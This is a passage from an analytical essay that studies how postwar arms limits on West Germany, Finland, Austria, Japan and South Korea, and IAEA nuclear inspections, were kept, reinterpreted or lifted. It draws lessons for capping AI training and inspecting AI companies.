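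West Germany sounded out other members and found that too few would accept an economic argument. Nor would enough of them accept that circumstances had changed since 1954, a ground on which international law sometimes releases a state from an obligation. West Germany therefore made a military case, arguing that it could not help the allies cut costs through joint weapons production unless it took part on equal terms. The commander supported the request, partly to keep warship repair yards in the country. Hansard (1980) records that on 21 July 1980 the Council unanimously cancelled all the remaining limits on West German warship building, along with the ban of 1968.

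### When the West German controls ended

Accounts date the end of the West German controls to either 1984 or 1986, because the bans on making conventional weapons ended before the controls on stocks of them. The WEU Council lifted the last of these bans, which had applied only to West Germany, on 27 June 1984. The Soviet Union protested, but as a non-member it had no vote. At a meeting in Rome that October, the members agreed to substantially reduce the controls on conventional stocks, which applied to all of them, by 1 January 1985 and to lift them by 1 January 1986. The commitments and controls on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons stayed in place.

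Gerhold reports that by then some members hesitated to lift the production bans because the agency's staff would have had too little to do. WEU's *Institutional Reform of W.E.U* (1984), which came out of the Rome meeting, announced that the members would adapt the organisation's institutions to its changed tasks. The agency was assigned studies of arms control, security and defence, and told to encourage European cooperation on armaments.

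### Finland: two overseers who disagreed

Finland fought alongside Germany against the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1944. The 1947 peace treaty limited its forces to 41,900 personnel, 60 aircraft and 10,000 tons of warships, and banned submarines, influence mines, guided missiles and weapons of German design. Each military limit would last until Finland agreed to change it with the Allies or, after joining the United Nations, with the Security Council. Finland joined in 1955, but the Cold War made agreement in the Security Council impossible.

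The Soviet Union had not wanted these limits. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the Allies in 1945 that Finland could not threaten Europe without a powerful ally such as Germany. Britain insisted on limits for all of Germany's smaller wartime partners, including Finland, because it feared that Moscow would turn them into military allies. It was particularly worried about Greece, because nearby Bulgaria and Romania were coming under Soviet influence.

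The two main overseers then disagreed about what the treaty meant. Britain thought that no more than 41,900 Finns could have military training, while the Soviet Union took a looser view. Finland counted only the professionals and conscripts serving at any one time. Conscripts went into the reserve after training, and Finland eventually had more than a million trained reservists. It planned to call up about 530,000 of them in a full mobilisation. In the early 1960s, when men born after the war reached conscription age, the number serving briefly rose above the ceiling. Finland notified both governments, and neither protested.

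Finland took a similar approach to aircraft. A British officer counted 123 in January 1951, but the Finns said that only combat aircraft counted towards the limit of 60. The treaty also required Finland to hand over or destroy its surplus weapons from the war within a year, and Järvenpää finds the wording unambiguous. Finland had enough weapons to equip fifteen divisions. Britain asked for the surplus in 1948, partly to arm its own allies, but the Soviet Union showed no interest and Finland kept the weapons. British officials kept bringing up the number of aircraft well into the 1950s, but Britain chose not to complain officially, and it sold Finland jets in 1953 and 1958.

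Missiles were harder to justify, because the treaty banned them outright. When Finland wanted them for air defence in the early 1960s, it argued that the ban covered only offensive weapons like the German V-1 and V-2, and that short-range defensive missiles had not existed when the Allies wrote the treaty. This time the Soviet Union was ready to sell, but Britain hesitated because its officials worried that if they accepted this reading, Finland would reinterpret other clauses too.

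Britain agreed in October 1962 that Finland could have defensive missiles, on condition that Finland buy roughly as many from Britain as from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union then made clear that it expected to supply all of Finland's surface-to-air missiles. Finland could not satisfy both, so it bought no surface-to-air missiles, only Soviet air-to-air missiles and British anti-tank missiles. Its cities went another fifteen years without missile defences against aircraft. The overseers had agreed to defensive missiles, but their rivalry over sales kept Finland from buying the ones it most wanted. When Finland asked for influence mines in 1982–83, both governments agreed quickly, and it bought some from each.

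Finland never changed the wording of the treaty. In 1990, with German unification approaching, a small group of Finnish officials considered asking the other signatories to amend it but decided this would be too cumbersome. On 21 September, nine days after the treaty that settled the status of a united Germany, Finland declared that the military limits had lost their meaning, except for the ban on nuclear weapons. It informed Britain and the Soviet Union but did not negotiate with them.

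### Austria: a limit that grew

The State Treaty of 1955 restored Austria's independence and ended its occupation by the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Much of its military section, including a ban on "self-propelled or guided missiles", followed the peace treaties of 1947. Late in the talks, the negotiators dropped the numerical limits on Austria's forces.

For several years Austria treated the missile clause as allowing some kinds of rocket. It bought enough rocket launchers for a battalion from Czechoslovakia in 1959, tested Swiss anti-tank missiles in the early 1960s and paraded a rocket launcher through Vienna in 1965. None of the four powers objected. But many Austrians thought Finland's agreement on missiles meant that Finland had renegotiated its treaty, and concluded that Austria would have to do the same.

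Between 1964 and 1970, Austria's defence minister tried to get the treaty changed. The Western powers apparently did not mind, but the Soviet Union repeatedly refused. Vetschera believes that Moscow objected to any change in the text rather than to the missiles themselves, because a change might have set a precedent for more sensitive clauses, such as the ban on union with Germany. He admits that the talks were secret and the sources are inconclusive. Because Austria had asked for permission and been refused, buying even a short-range missile would have looked like defiance.

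The ban on missiles became useful to Austrian politicians who had other reasons for not buying them. Bruno Kreisky, the Socialist chancellor from 1970, put foreign policy ahead of military defence and did not want to provoke Moscow. When his defence minister, Karl Lütgendorf, called the treaty's military clauses outdated in 1977, the Soviet press attacked him and Kreisky publicly disagreed with him. Kreisky said that reopening the treaty a year earlier would have hurt the Austrian Kurt Waldheim's chances of re-election as UN Secretary-General, which the Soviet Union had supported.

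Researchers at Austria's National Defence Academy eventually argued that the clause had only ever covered long-range offensive weapons, so Austria could buy defensive missiles without changing or reinterpreting the treaty. Austrian officials also discreetly persuaded the editors of the *Military Balance*, an annual survey of the world's armed forces, to stop mentioning the ban. The Socialist Party dropped its official opposition in 1987, and two years later Austria chose a Swedish anti-tank missile. None of the four powers officially protested. In November 1990 Austria told them that it considered the military clauses obsolete, apart from its obligation not to have nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and all four accepted this.

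Vetschera wrote one of the studies behind the Austrian argument, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The lack of protest before 1965 supports his reading, but as late as August 1987 the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* insisted that buying guided weapons would break the treaty. The Soviet Union may have become more flexible by 1989 for reasons largely unrelated to the researchers' argument. Vetschera admits that it could probably have stopped the purchase with a firm objection.

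### What a veto preserved

The consent rule preserved the wording of Finland's and Austria's limits for decades, but the wording did not reliably show how much the limits restrained either country. Finland built a far larger reserve than Britain thought the treaty allowed. Austria went without anti-tank missiles for about 25 years because of a ban that, on Vetschera's reading, did not cover them. The overseers' veto over amendments gave them no control over how the limits were interpreted unless they were willing to dispute an interpretation. In Finland, the two main overseers rarely objected together.

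The limits delayed Finland's purchase of missiles and mines. When the limits ended, Finland could buy German weapons, have more than 60 fighters and train a home guard. Järvenpää thinks the freedom to train people outside the armed forces may have been the most important of these changes. But he also says Finland's defence budget had restricted its forces more than the treaty had. Without the ceiling, Finland would probably have bought few more fighters.

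The text of West Germany's limits changed repeatedly, and for most of the period the limits kept up with what its allies wanted it to have. They restrained the country most clearly in the 1970s, when its shipyards lost export orders, although by then probably few of its allies still feared a German attack. The limits had become a commercial advantage for neighbouring shipbuilders. Britain had similarly used its say over Finland's missiles to sell its own. An overseer may therefore withhold consent even when it no longer distrusts the restrained party.

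This would matter for an AI treaty in which the United States and China both had to agree before a compute cap could rise. Either could withhold consent in order to hold back the other's companies, even if it no longer thought larger models dangerous. The two governments could also keep the cap unchanged but let developers interpret "training run" generously, much as Finland did with its aircraft. A consent rule would therefore need to settle who interprets the cap as well as who can change it, and give someone a reason to object when a developer stretches its meaning.

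Even the text lasted only while the restrained party was unwilling to reject it openly or expected others to resist if it did. Finland did not ask for the consent its treaty required, and it faced no penalty. By the time it acted, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and Germany was about to reunite, so neither Britain nor the Soviet Union had much reason to defend the limits. The same declaration would have been much riskier in 1950.

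All three countries kept their commitments on nuclear weapons when they shed their limits on conventional ones. Each had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975. It went further than the country's 1954 promise because it covered buying and possessing nuclear weapons as well as making them. It also replaced a restriction aimed at one country with a rule that applied to many, so keeping it did not single out West Germany as a former enemy. The three governments may not have wanted nuclear weapons anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the treaty restrained them.

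## Limits kept by domestic politics or traded for protection

Finland and Austria needed the consent of their former overseers to change their limits, and West Germany needed the votes of its allies. Japan needed no outsider's approval after the Allied occupation ended in 1952. Its peace treaty contained no arms limits, yet Japan restricted its own forces, military spending and arms exports for decades, and its constitution still renounces war. South Korea, an American ally throughout, accepted an American ceiling on its missiles from 1979 to 2021. Neither country's limits depended on an overseer that expected an attack. Domestic politics preserved Japan's limits, while South Korea accepted its ceiling in exchange for technology from the United States, which also protected it.

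### How Japan came to have no overseer

In July 1945 the Allies announced that they would occupy Japan until there was "convincing proof that Japan's war-making power is destroyed". The chapter on Japan in Tanner's volume describes how quickly that proof came. Japan's own general staff began planning demobilisation straight after the surrender. In September the occupation authorities banned the production of arms, warships and all aircraft, including civilian ones, as well as research on separating uranium. By the end of November the general staff and the army and navy ministries no longer existed.

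Officials of the American-led occupation also drafted the constitution that took effect in May 1947. In Article 9, Japan renounces war and undertakes never to maintain armed forces or other "war potential". The United States planned outside controls as well, and in June 1946 it sent Britain, the Soviet Union and China a draft treaty to keep Japan disarmed. The text was the same as that of a draft for Germany. Japan would not have been a party to the treaty, and the Japanese Foreign Ministry objected that the country would be handing the four powers a blank cheque.

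The Cold War ended that plan. By October 1948 American policy was to punish Japan as little as possible in the peace treaty. In July 1950, two weeks into the Korean War, General MacArthur, the occupation's commander, ordered Japan to set up a National Police Reserve, which later grew into the Self-Defense Forces. That September John Foster Dulles, the American negotiator, outlined a treaty with no limits on Japanese rearmament. He thought a revival of Japanese militarism was very unlikely, and the State Department reportedly wanted to avoid repeating Versailles.

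Australia and New Zealand still feared Japan. Australia wanted the peace treaty to limit the size and type of Japan's armaments, and it proposed that the Allies supervise imports of munitions and destroy any shipbuilding capacity Japan did not need in peacetime. The United States refused these limits but offered protection instead, signing the ANZUS security treaty with both countries on 1 September 1951. When an overseer has come to trust a restrained party but others have not, it can sometimes win them over by offering to defend them.

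The Japanese government, meanwhile, resisted American pressure to rearm. When Dulles asked Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida in January 1951 how Japan would help to defend the free world, Yoshida answered that it was too early to say. The next day, Japanese officials argued in a memorandum that rearmament would crash the economy, cause the kind of unrest that Communists wanted, and alarm neighbours who feared another Japanese attack. Dulles replied that Japan's reluctance was understandable but did not excuse it from contributing. Article 9, which American officials had drafted and which had taken effect less than four years earlier, appeared to forbid the rearmament that the United States now wanted.

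### What kept Japan's limits in place

Japan did build armed forces, but successive governments held that the constitution allowed only the minimum needed for self-defence. This ruled out weapons such as intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers and offensive aircraft carriers. In April 1967 the government banned arms exports to communist countries, countries under a United Nations arms embargo, and countries in or near a conflict. That December Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow others to bring them in. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a resolution in support. In 1976 the government extended the export ban to nearly all countries. Until 1986 it kept defence spending below 1 per cent of gross national product.

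The courts did less to maintain these limits than one might expect. Japan's Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional, so the government's own lawyers mostly determined what Article 9 meant in practice. Their opinions constrained later governments, which had to explain any departure to the Diet. But a determined cabinet could still adopt a new reading. Government lawyers had long held that Japan could not fight to defend another country unless Japan itself was under attack. In 2014 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet decided, without changing the text of Article 9, that Japan could do so if the attack threatened its survival. ABC Color's *Takaichi busca resolver "lo más rápido posible" la reforma de la Constitución* (2026) recounts that Sanae Takaichi, Abe's protégée and now prime minister, invoked collective defence in November 2025 when she spoke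 of possible military action if China attacked Taiwan.

Voters and coalition partners slowed changes more often than they stopped them. When Abe's government proposed looser arms export rules in February 2014, 66 per cent of Japanese opposed them, according to a poll cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan, Germany shake off WWII arms constraints*. The government loosened the rules anyway that April. But according to *Japan's New Arms Export Policy*, a 2024 analysis, the only significant results over the next decade were joint development and component transfers with the United States and a few non-lethal sales in Southeast Asia. In 2023 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its junior partner, Komeito, could not agree on whether Japan could export weapons it had developed with partners to other countries, so the government left that question out of the new rules it issued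 in December.

The 1951 memorandum cited fear among Japan's neighbours as a reason not to rearm. China and South Korea objected when Abe loosened the export rules in 2014, but China's growing strength was his main reason for doing so. The Christian Science Monitor contrasts Japan with Germany, which by then was the world's third-largest arms dealer and had sent troops to Kosovo and Afghanistan without alarming its neighbours. Germany had reconciled with them and acted together with its allies, so its limits ended with far less protest.

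The export ban also kept Japan from developing a large arms industry that could campaign against it. *Japan's Tentative Entry Into a Shifting Global Arms Market* (Oros and Yousif 2026), published by the Stimson Center, notes that arms makers could sell only to their own government or produce jointly with the United States, so they could not cut costs by producing on a larger scale. *Japan lifts ban on lethal weapons exports in major change* (Yamaguchi 2026) reports that dozens of contractors left the business. The industry's weakness helped the ban last for a long time, but it became an argument for ending the ban once the government wanted to rearm. In *Why Japan is now opening its door to lethal weapons exports* (Ryall 2026), the political scientist Margarita Estevez-Abe says that Washington has been pressing its allies to spend more on defence, and that Takaichi wants the money to build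 up Japanese industry rather than buy American weapons. Estevez-Abe doubts that such an industry can survive without customers abroad.

The chapter in Tanner's volume says Japan's self-imposed limits were also possible because a security pact committed the United States to defend the country. Japan therefore kept its limits not only because it had adopted them as its own but also because it had American protection, and doubts about that protection are now among its reasons for rearming.

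### How Japan loosened its limits

The spending ceiling was the first of these limits to end, when the cabinet decided in January 1987 not to apply it to that year's budget. Spending rose to 1.004 per cent of GNP in 1987 and 1.013 per cent in 1988, then fell back to 0.954 per cent by 1991. Removing the cap had almost no effect at first, perhaps because habit and public opinion still restrained spending, or because the economy was growing too fast for the share to rise. In 1992, after a long debate, the Diet let the Self-Defense Forces join United Nations peacekeeping operations.

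Japan loosened its limits on arms exports in stages. In 1983 the government agreed to transfer military technology to the United States, and in 2014 Abe's cabinet replaced the near-total ban with rules that allowed some non-lethal exports. In December 2023 the cabinet permitted the sale of complete weapons made under foreign licence back to the country that had licensed them, which let Japan send Patriot missiles to the United States. It also allowed exports of finished equipment for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping, even if it carried weapons. In March 2024 the cabinet cleared the way for Japan's part in a fighter aircraft project with Britain and Italy.

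Takaichi's cabinet removed the five categories on 21 April 2026. Japan can now sell fighter jets, missiles and destroyers to the 17 countries that have defence equipment agreements with it. The National Security Council must approve each sale, and the government will monitor what buyers do with the weapons. It says it will not sell lethal weapons to countries at war, but allows for exceptions. On 18 April, Australia, which in 1951 had wanted the Allies to destroy Japan's surplus shipyards, signed an agreement for Japanese-designed frigates. Japan will build the first three.

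The non-nuclear principles are also under review. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), citing the Nikkei newspaper, reports that Takaichi told the Diet in October that her government still upheld the principles but that their wording in Japan's security documents was open to discussion. News On Japan's *Japan Considers Emergency Exception to Nuclear Weapons Ban* reports that by November the government was considering a formal exception that would let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency. The government planned to finish revising the security documents by the end of 2026.

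Article 9 itself has never changed. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house of the Diet and then a majority in a national referendum. Sakaiya's *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (2026) notes that the LDP won two-thirds of the lower house on its own in February 2026, but the governing coalition has no majority in the upper house. The coalition parties also disagree on what the amendment should say. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the LDP would keep the present wording and add a clause recognising the Self-Defense Forces, while its new partner, the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the ban on war potential and establish a national defence force. Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by the LDP's convention in February 2027. As of early November 2026, the Diet had made little progress on Article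 9.

Public opinion alone does not explain which limits survived. Sakaiya finds that voters broadly support the military build-up but do not share the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending. In a Kyodo poll reported in May by Japan Today's *Takaichi reaffirms push to revise Constitution for modern times*, 73 per cent wanted politicians to prioritise a broad cross-party consensus before any amendment. Most Japanese had also opposed the export rules of 2014, but the cabinet could change export rules without a referendum. The procedure for amending Article 9 gave the public and the opposition a chance to block changes to its wording, but the cabinet could still reinterpret it.

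### South Korea's missile ceiling

South Korea accepted its ceiling soon after trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes the country's military ruler's failed attempt between 1972 and 1978 to obtain missiles and the material for a bomb. In the mid-1970s, the United States worked with Canada and France to stop him from buying sensitive nuclear technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part I* (2017). South Korea tested its first ballistic missile in 1978.

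American officials sent a letter demanding that South Korea stop developing missiles. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?*, the South Korean defence minister then "voluntarily" promised in 1979 not to develop missiles with a range above 180 kilometres or a warhead above 500 kilograms. The quotation marks are the newspaper's, and it is hard to call the promise freely given when South Korea depended on the United States for its defence. In return, the United States supplied technology for missiles within those limits. The two governments revised the limits four times before ending them.

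| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | United States offers missile technology |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | Longer-range missiles allowed for research |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg at full range, more at shorter ranges | |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit | |
| 2020 | 800 km | No limit | Solid fuel allowed in space rockets |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit | Guidelines end |

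The guidelines were still classified when they ended, and published accounts differ on some details. Arms Control Association's *Biden and Moon Discuss North Korea* gives the original range as 150 kilometres, and Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021) dates the increase to 300 kilometres to 1997. Wagner's *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* reported the increase when South Korea announced it in January 2001, so 2001 is the more reliable date. Secrecy also made compliance hard for outsiders to judge. In 1999 the press claimed that South Korea was developing missiles that broke the agreement, and South Korean and US officials denied it.

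### Why a trusted ally stayed capped

The United States feared that a South Korean missile might one day carry a South Korean nuclear warhead, not that South Korea would attack it. Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) says the missile guidelines were mainly meant to build confidence that South Korea could not make a plausible delivery system for nuclear weapons. Decades as a loyal ally did little to ease that fear, because a loyal ally might still want its own bomb, especially if it doubted that the United States would defend it. *Solid Ambitions* notes that by 2020 such doubts and North Korea's growing arsenal had revived the debate in Seoul about nuclear weapons.

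A global rule also made it harder for the United States to make an exception for South Korea. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary group of states that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. From 1993, Wagner explains, the United States required new members without nuclear weapons to give up their own missiles above that threshold. When South Korea asked for a higher ceiling in 1995, it had a reason to accept 300 kilometres because membership would give it access to other members' civilian rocket technology. The talks still took five years. Wagner thinks the two governments probably also delayed the announcement until President Clinton had decided not to visit North Korea, where he had hoped to negotiate a separate missile deal.

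Later increases came as the threat from North Korea grew. In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled the island of Yeonpyeong. In 2012 the range limit rose to 800 kilometres, enough to reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu. The payload limit ended in 2017, during a rapid series of North Korean missile tests. These changes let South Korea pursue its most urgent military aims without rejecting the guidelines, which probably helped the arrangement last.

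But the 2017 change also weakened the limit on range, because a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. South Korea developed the Hyunmoo-4, which reportedly carries 2,000 kilograms for 800 kilometres. Carnegie estimates that it would fly more than 1,000 kilometres with half that load, though the range limit still barred South Korea from officially deploying it as a longer-range missile.

The ceiling on South Korea's missiles ended in May 2021 at a summit in Washington. Kim (2021), in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*, describes the decision as part of a wider rebalancing of the alliance, in which South Korea had just agreed to pay more towards the cost of American forces. South Korea's prime minister said the country had gained "missile sovereignty" for the first time in 42 years. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea readies solid-fuel rocket launch as rivalry with North intensifies*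 reports that in October 2026 the government revealed a hypersonic weapons programme it had long kept secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still binds South Korea.

### Could an AI company adopt a limit as its own?

An AI company's charter could work like Article 9. It might forbid training runs above a certain size without an independent trustee's approval, and require the consent of both the trustee and two-thirds of shareholders to change that rule. This would be harder to undo than the safety policies AI companies publish today, which they can usually rewrite on their own, much as the Japanese cabinet rewrote its export rules. But the company could still stretch the meaning of "training run", as developers could under a treaty. Japan reinterpreted Article 9 in 2014 in public, before a parliament and a critical press, whereas a company's lawyers could reinterpret its charter in a private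 memo. The charter would be more durable if the company had to publish its interpretations and the trustee could challenge them in court.

Employees are the closest equivalent to Japan's voters. They can refuse to work on a project, and those with rare skills are costly to replace. But they often hold shares, so they may profit if the company drops a limit, while few Japanese voters stood to make money from arms exports. The employees who care most about a limit may also resign when the company weakens it, leaving fewer people to object to the next change, whereas Japanese pacifists mostly stayed in Japan and kept voting.

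Customers and insurers could add outside pressure. A bank might refuse to buy a model unless independent experts had tested it, and an insurer might make a capability cap a condition of cover, which it would have to reconsider at each renewal. However, customers mainly care about failures that would hurt them, and many would welcome a more capable model. An insurer would lose at most the payout it had agreed to, which could be tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. It would also probably lower its premiums after years without a claim, even for a developer that was only waiting for its limits to end.

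Japan's arms industry suggests that a company should adopt a limit before it earns money from what the limit forbids. A company that has never sold AI agents able to do research unsupervised has no sales team or investors who depend on income from them. But once a competitor starts selling them, the company's managers will face the argument that the limit is destroying a business the country or company needs, as Japanese arms makers could argue in 2026.

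### What could an AI company receive in exchange?

A government could offer a company advanced chips, public contracts or protection from some lawsuits in return for accepting a capability cap and inspections. Chips would give more lasting leverage than the missile technology that South Korea received, because South Korea could keep what it had learned, while a company needs new chips as its old ones fall behind. An overseer could supply chips in instalments and stop if the company broke the agreement, but this would work only while the company had no other supplier. A chip maker acting alone would be a poor overseer, because it earns more when its customers train larger models.

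Public contracts could work against the cap. A government that buys AI for its armed forces may want the most capable model available, and the agency that signs the contract may have more influence than the one that enforces the cap. The United States was in a similar position when it pressed Japan to rearm soon after helping to write Article 9. The company could also ask for a higher cap whenever a foreign rival released a better model, as South Korea asked for looser limits on its missiles when North Korea's improved. Such an exchange may therefore keep the company willing to negotiate and accept inspections for decades without keeping the cap at a level the overseer considers safe.

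Protection is the hardest part of either case to reproduce for an AI company. Japan and South Korea could accept limits that their neighbours did not share because the United States had promised to fight for them. Nobody can promise an AI company that it will survive against a competitor with no cap. A government could come closest by imposing the same cap on the competitor, which had not volunteered for it. A limit that one company adopts willingly may therefore last only if someone is prepared to impose it on others.

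## Reducing nuclear inspections while keeping the ban

Japan and South Korea have loosened or dropped many of their other limits, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty still forbids them to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that members without such weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. If several years of checks turn up no sign of cheating, the IAEA formally records its trust in a public statement and inspects the country less often, but the ban doesn't change. The IAEA keeps inspecting the countries it trusts, unlike the Allies, who ended their inspections in Germany in 1927.

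### Declarations and accounts

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and lets inspectors check the declaration. *保障措置*, a Japan Atomic Energy Agency guide to safeguards, gives their purpose as detecting any diversion to weapons in time and deterring it through the risk of early detection.

The operator of a plant measures what comes in, what goes out and what is left. Inspectors audit the books, take their own measurements and work out the *material unaccounted for*:

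material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors need to know whether the gap could hide a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. A fuel plant at Tokai, on Japan's Pacific coast, can process about a tonne of plutonium a year, according to Nagatani, Asano and colleagues in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*. A 1 per cent error over a year's production there would be about 10 kilograms. Inspectors therefore make this comparison more than once a year, and they use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

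How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium oxide within a month and, under ordinary safeguards, of spent reactor fuel within three months. For natural uranium, which needs far more processing, it allows a year. These goals correspond to the critical time in Avenhaus's model of inspection.

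### What Iraq's accounts left out

Accounts cover only what a state declares. Iraq passed the IAEA's checks on its declared material until 1991, when it lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction. By the end of that year, a new UN commission and the IAEA had inspected about 120 sites over 23 trips and found three uranium enrichment programmes and an advanced design for a nuclear weapon. The chapter on Iraq in Tanner's 1992 volume, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, adds that foreign governments had not imagined how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got.

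The inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but they needed to know where to look. In June 1991 Iraq was moving calutrons, machines that enrich uranium using magnets, around the country on lorries. Guards kept the inspectors out of one barracks until the lorries had gone. Headquarters in New York then sent the team to a site at Fallujah, where guards fired warning shots as the inspectors chased the departing lorries. Iraq admitted to enriching uranium only after the Security Council intervened. Even so, the chapter credits the discovery to an informant, who explained soil or equipment samples and satellite photographs that the analysts had not understood.

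North Korea's undeclared activities came to light at about the same time. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state then also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research, imports, exports and future plans. Inspectors can visit places where it has declared no nuclear material, with 24 hours' notice or, in some cases, two hours'. These visits, called complementary access, are meant to find what the state's accounts of its nuclear material would miss.

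### The broader conclusion

With both agreements in force, the IAEA can look for signs that a state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. If it finds none, it can draw the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the state "remained in peaceful activities". In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and 75 of those received the broader conclusion, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 others, the IAEA could vouch only for the material the states had declared.

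The IAEA issues its conclusions every year, so it can withhold a conclusion from a state that received it the year before. It cannot do much about states with very little nuclear material that still use an old protocol that suspends most inspections. The IAEA warned in 2025 that the protocol significantly affects its ability to reach a credible conclusion about those states.

A state planning to cheat later could also receive a finding of "no indication" of cheating, as the Bayesian account of clean records showed. But the IAEA uses the finding to decide how many inspectors to send next year, not whether a state may have nuclear weapons. To set the number of inspectors, it mainly needs to know whether the state is complying now.

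A state with the broader conclusion can move to *integrated safeguards*. Under this system, according to JAEA's guide *統合保障措置*, the IAEA makes fewer routine inspections but relies more on short-notice or unannounced visits. Australia was the first state to qualify, in 2001.

### Inspection in Japan before and after

Japan's Additional Protocol took effect in December 1999, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion in June 2004, four and a half years later. Integrated safeguards began at Japan's ordinary power reactors that September and at its uranium fuel plants in January 2005. The time allowed for detecting a diversion of spent fuel rose from three months to a year.

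Reducing inspections took longer for plutonium. The IAEA's advisers recommended keeping its one-month goal, so inspectors had to find a way to meet that goal with less work. Nagatani and colleagues recount that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the Tokai plant, proposed its own method in March 2004, before the IAEA had announced its conclusion. The IAEA asked to extend the plan to the whole Tokai site, and the two sides agreed on the concept only in March 2007. *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*, by Asano, Takahashi and colleagues, compares the old routine at the plant with the planned one.

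| | Old routine | Planned routine |
|---|---|---|
| Interim inspections a year | 11, on dates set in advance | Fewer than 10, on random dates |
| Notice on the day | Not needed | 30 minutes |
| Inspectors' work on them | 154 person-days | About 20 person-days |
| Days the plant stops for them | 22 | None |
| Operator's accounts | Monthly | More often, for example weekly |
| Annual stocktake | About 30 person-days | About 30 person-days |

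Counting the annual stocktake, the plan would reduce inspection from about 184 person-days a year to 50, a 73 per cent cut. A person-day is one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours. These figures for the plan come from the operator, which stood to gain from it because its staff did more than twice as much work preparing for inspections as the inspectors themselves did.

Random dates make up for some of the lost visits. Suppose a cheating operator needs ten working days to remove plutonium and hide the traces. If visits were monthly and on known dates, it could do this between two visits without risk. With ten visits spread at random over 240 working days, there would be about a 35 per cent chance of a visit during those ten days. That is still too low for material that could be made into a bomb, so the plan adds frequent accounts from the operator and detectors that measure plutonium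 canisters as they move and send the readings to the inspectors' office.

The IAEA began a three-year trial at the Tokai site in 2008. In *The site approach*, Kikuchi, Iso and other Japanese officials and plant staff report that the work of Japan's own inspectors there fell by about 30 per cent. They thought the IAEA's work might fall by a similar amount, since the two inspect together. The saving across the whole site was much smaller than the saving planned for the one plant, partly because two national inspectors had to stand by in case the IAEA called a random inspection. Kikuchi and colleagues also warned that random visits alone could hardly ensure timely detection at a large plutonium plant.

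Countrywide figures also cover only Japan's own inspectors. They worked 2,311 person-days in 2002, according to *最近の我が国における保障措置の実施状況* (2003), a report from the science ministry (MEXT). ATOMICA, an online nuclear encyclopaedia, gives 2,460 for 2004. The Nuclear Regulation Authority counted 1,954 in 2025, 15 per cent below 2002 and 21 per cent below 2004. Integrated safeguards do not explain the whole decline. Many reactors shut after the Fukushima accident of 2011, while a large new reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from spent fuel, added work.

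In 2025, IAEA inspectors in Japan spent 717 person-days at three reprocessing facilities and only 183 at 58 power reactors. Japan had not finished building its big reprocessing plant and was dismantling its older one, but this part of the industry held more than 30 tonnes of plutonium. Even after two decades of trust, the IAEA had only slightly reduced its search for undeclared activity. It made 25 complementary access visits in 2025, compared with 30 in 2002.

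### Iraq's long-term monitoring

Iraq's inspectors planned for the opposite case, a state that would stay under suspicion after it had disarmed. In October 1991 the Security Council unanimously approved plans for long-term monitoring. Iraq would have to declare everything related to the banned weapons, and inspectors could go anywhere at any time without notice and use their own aircraft. Iraq could do no nuclear work except use isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. This restriction went far beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets its members run reactors and even enrich uranium under inspection.

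Iraq refused to make the declarations until February 1992, and the monitoring had still not begun by March. The UNIDIR chapter, whose author had worked on the inspections, argues that the system could last only with steady support from the Security Council. The agreement of the Council's five permanent members was formally enough, but the chapter suggests that a sizeable minority of other states could make it politically hard to keep up the pressure.

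The chapter also describes how governments that supplied intelligence readily accepted the inspectors' discoveries but tended to keep their own higher estimates when a search found nothing. The commission set up a unit to make its own assessments of information, partly so that its chairman could resist claims that Iraq was hiding more in areas his inspectors had already covered thoroughly. An overseer that discounts every clean result will never come to trust the restrained party, however well that party behaves. The broader conclusion reduces this problem because the IAEA's own staff weigh the evidence and publish a result that other governments have to respond to.

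The 1991 plans gave Iraq no comparable route back to ordinary treatment. An IAEA table from the early 2000s still excluded Iraq from its count of states under normal safeguards, because inspections there came under Security Council resolutions.

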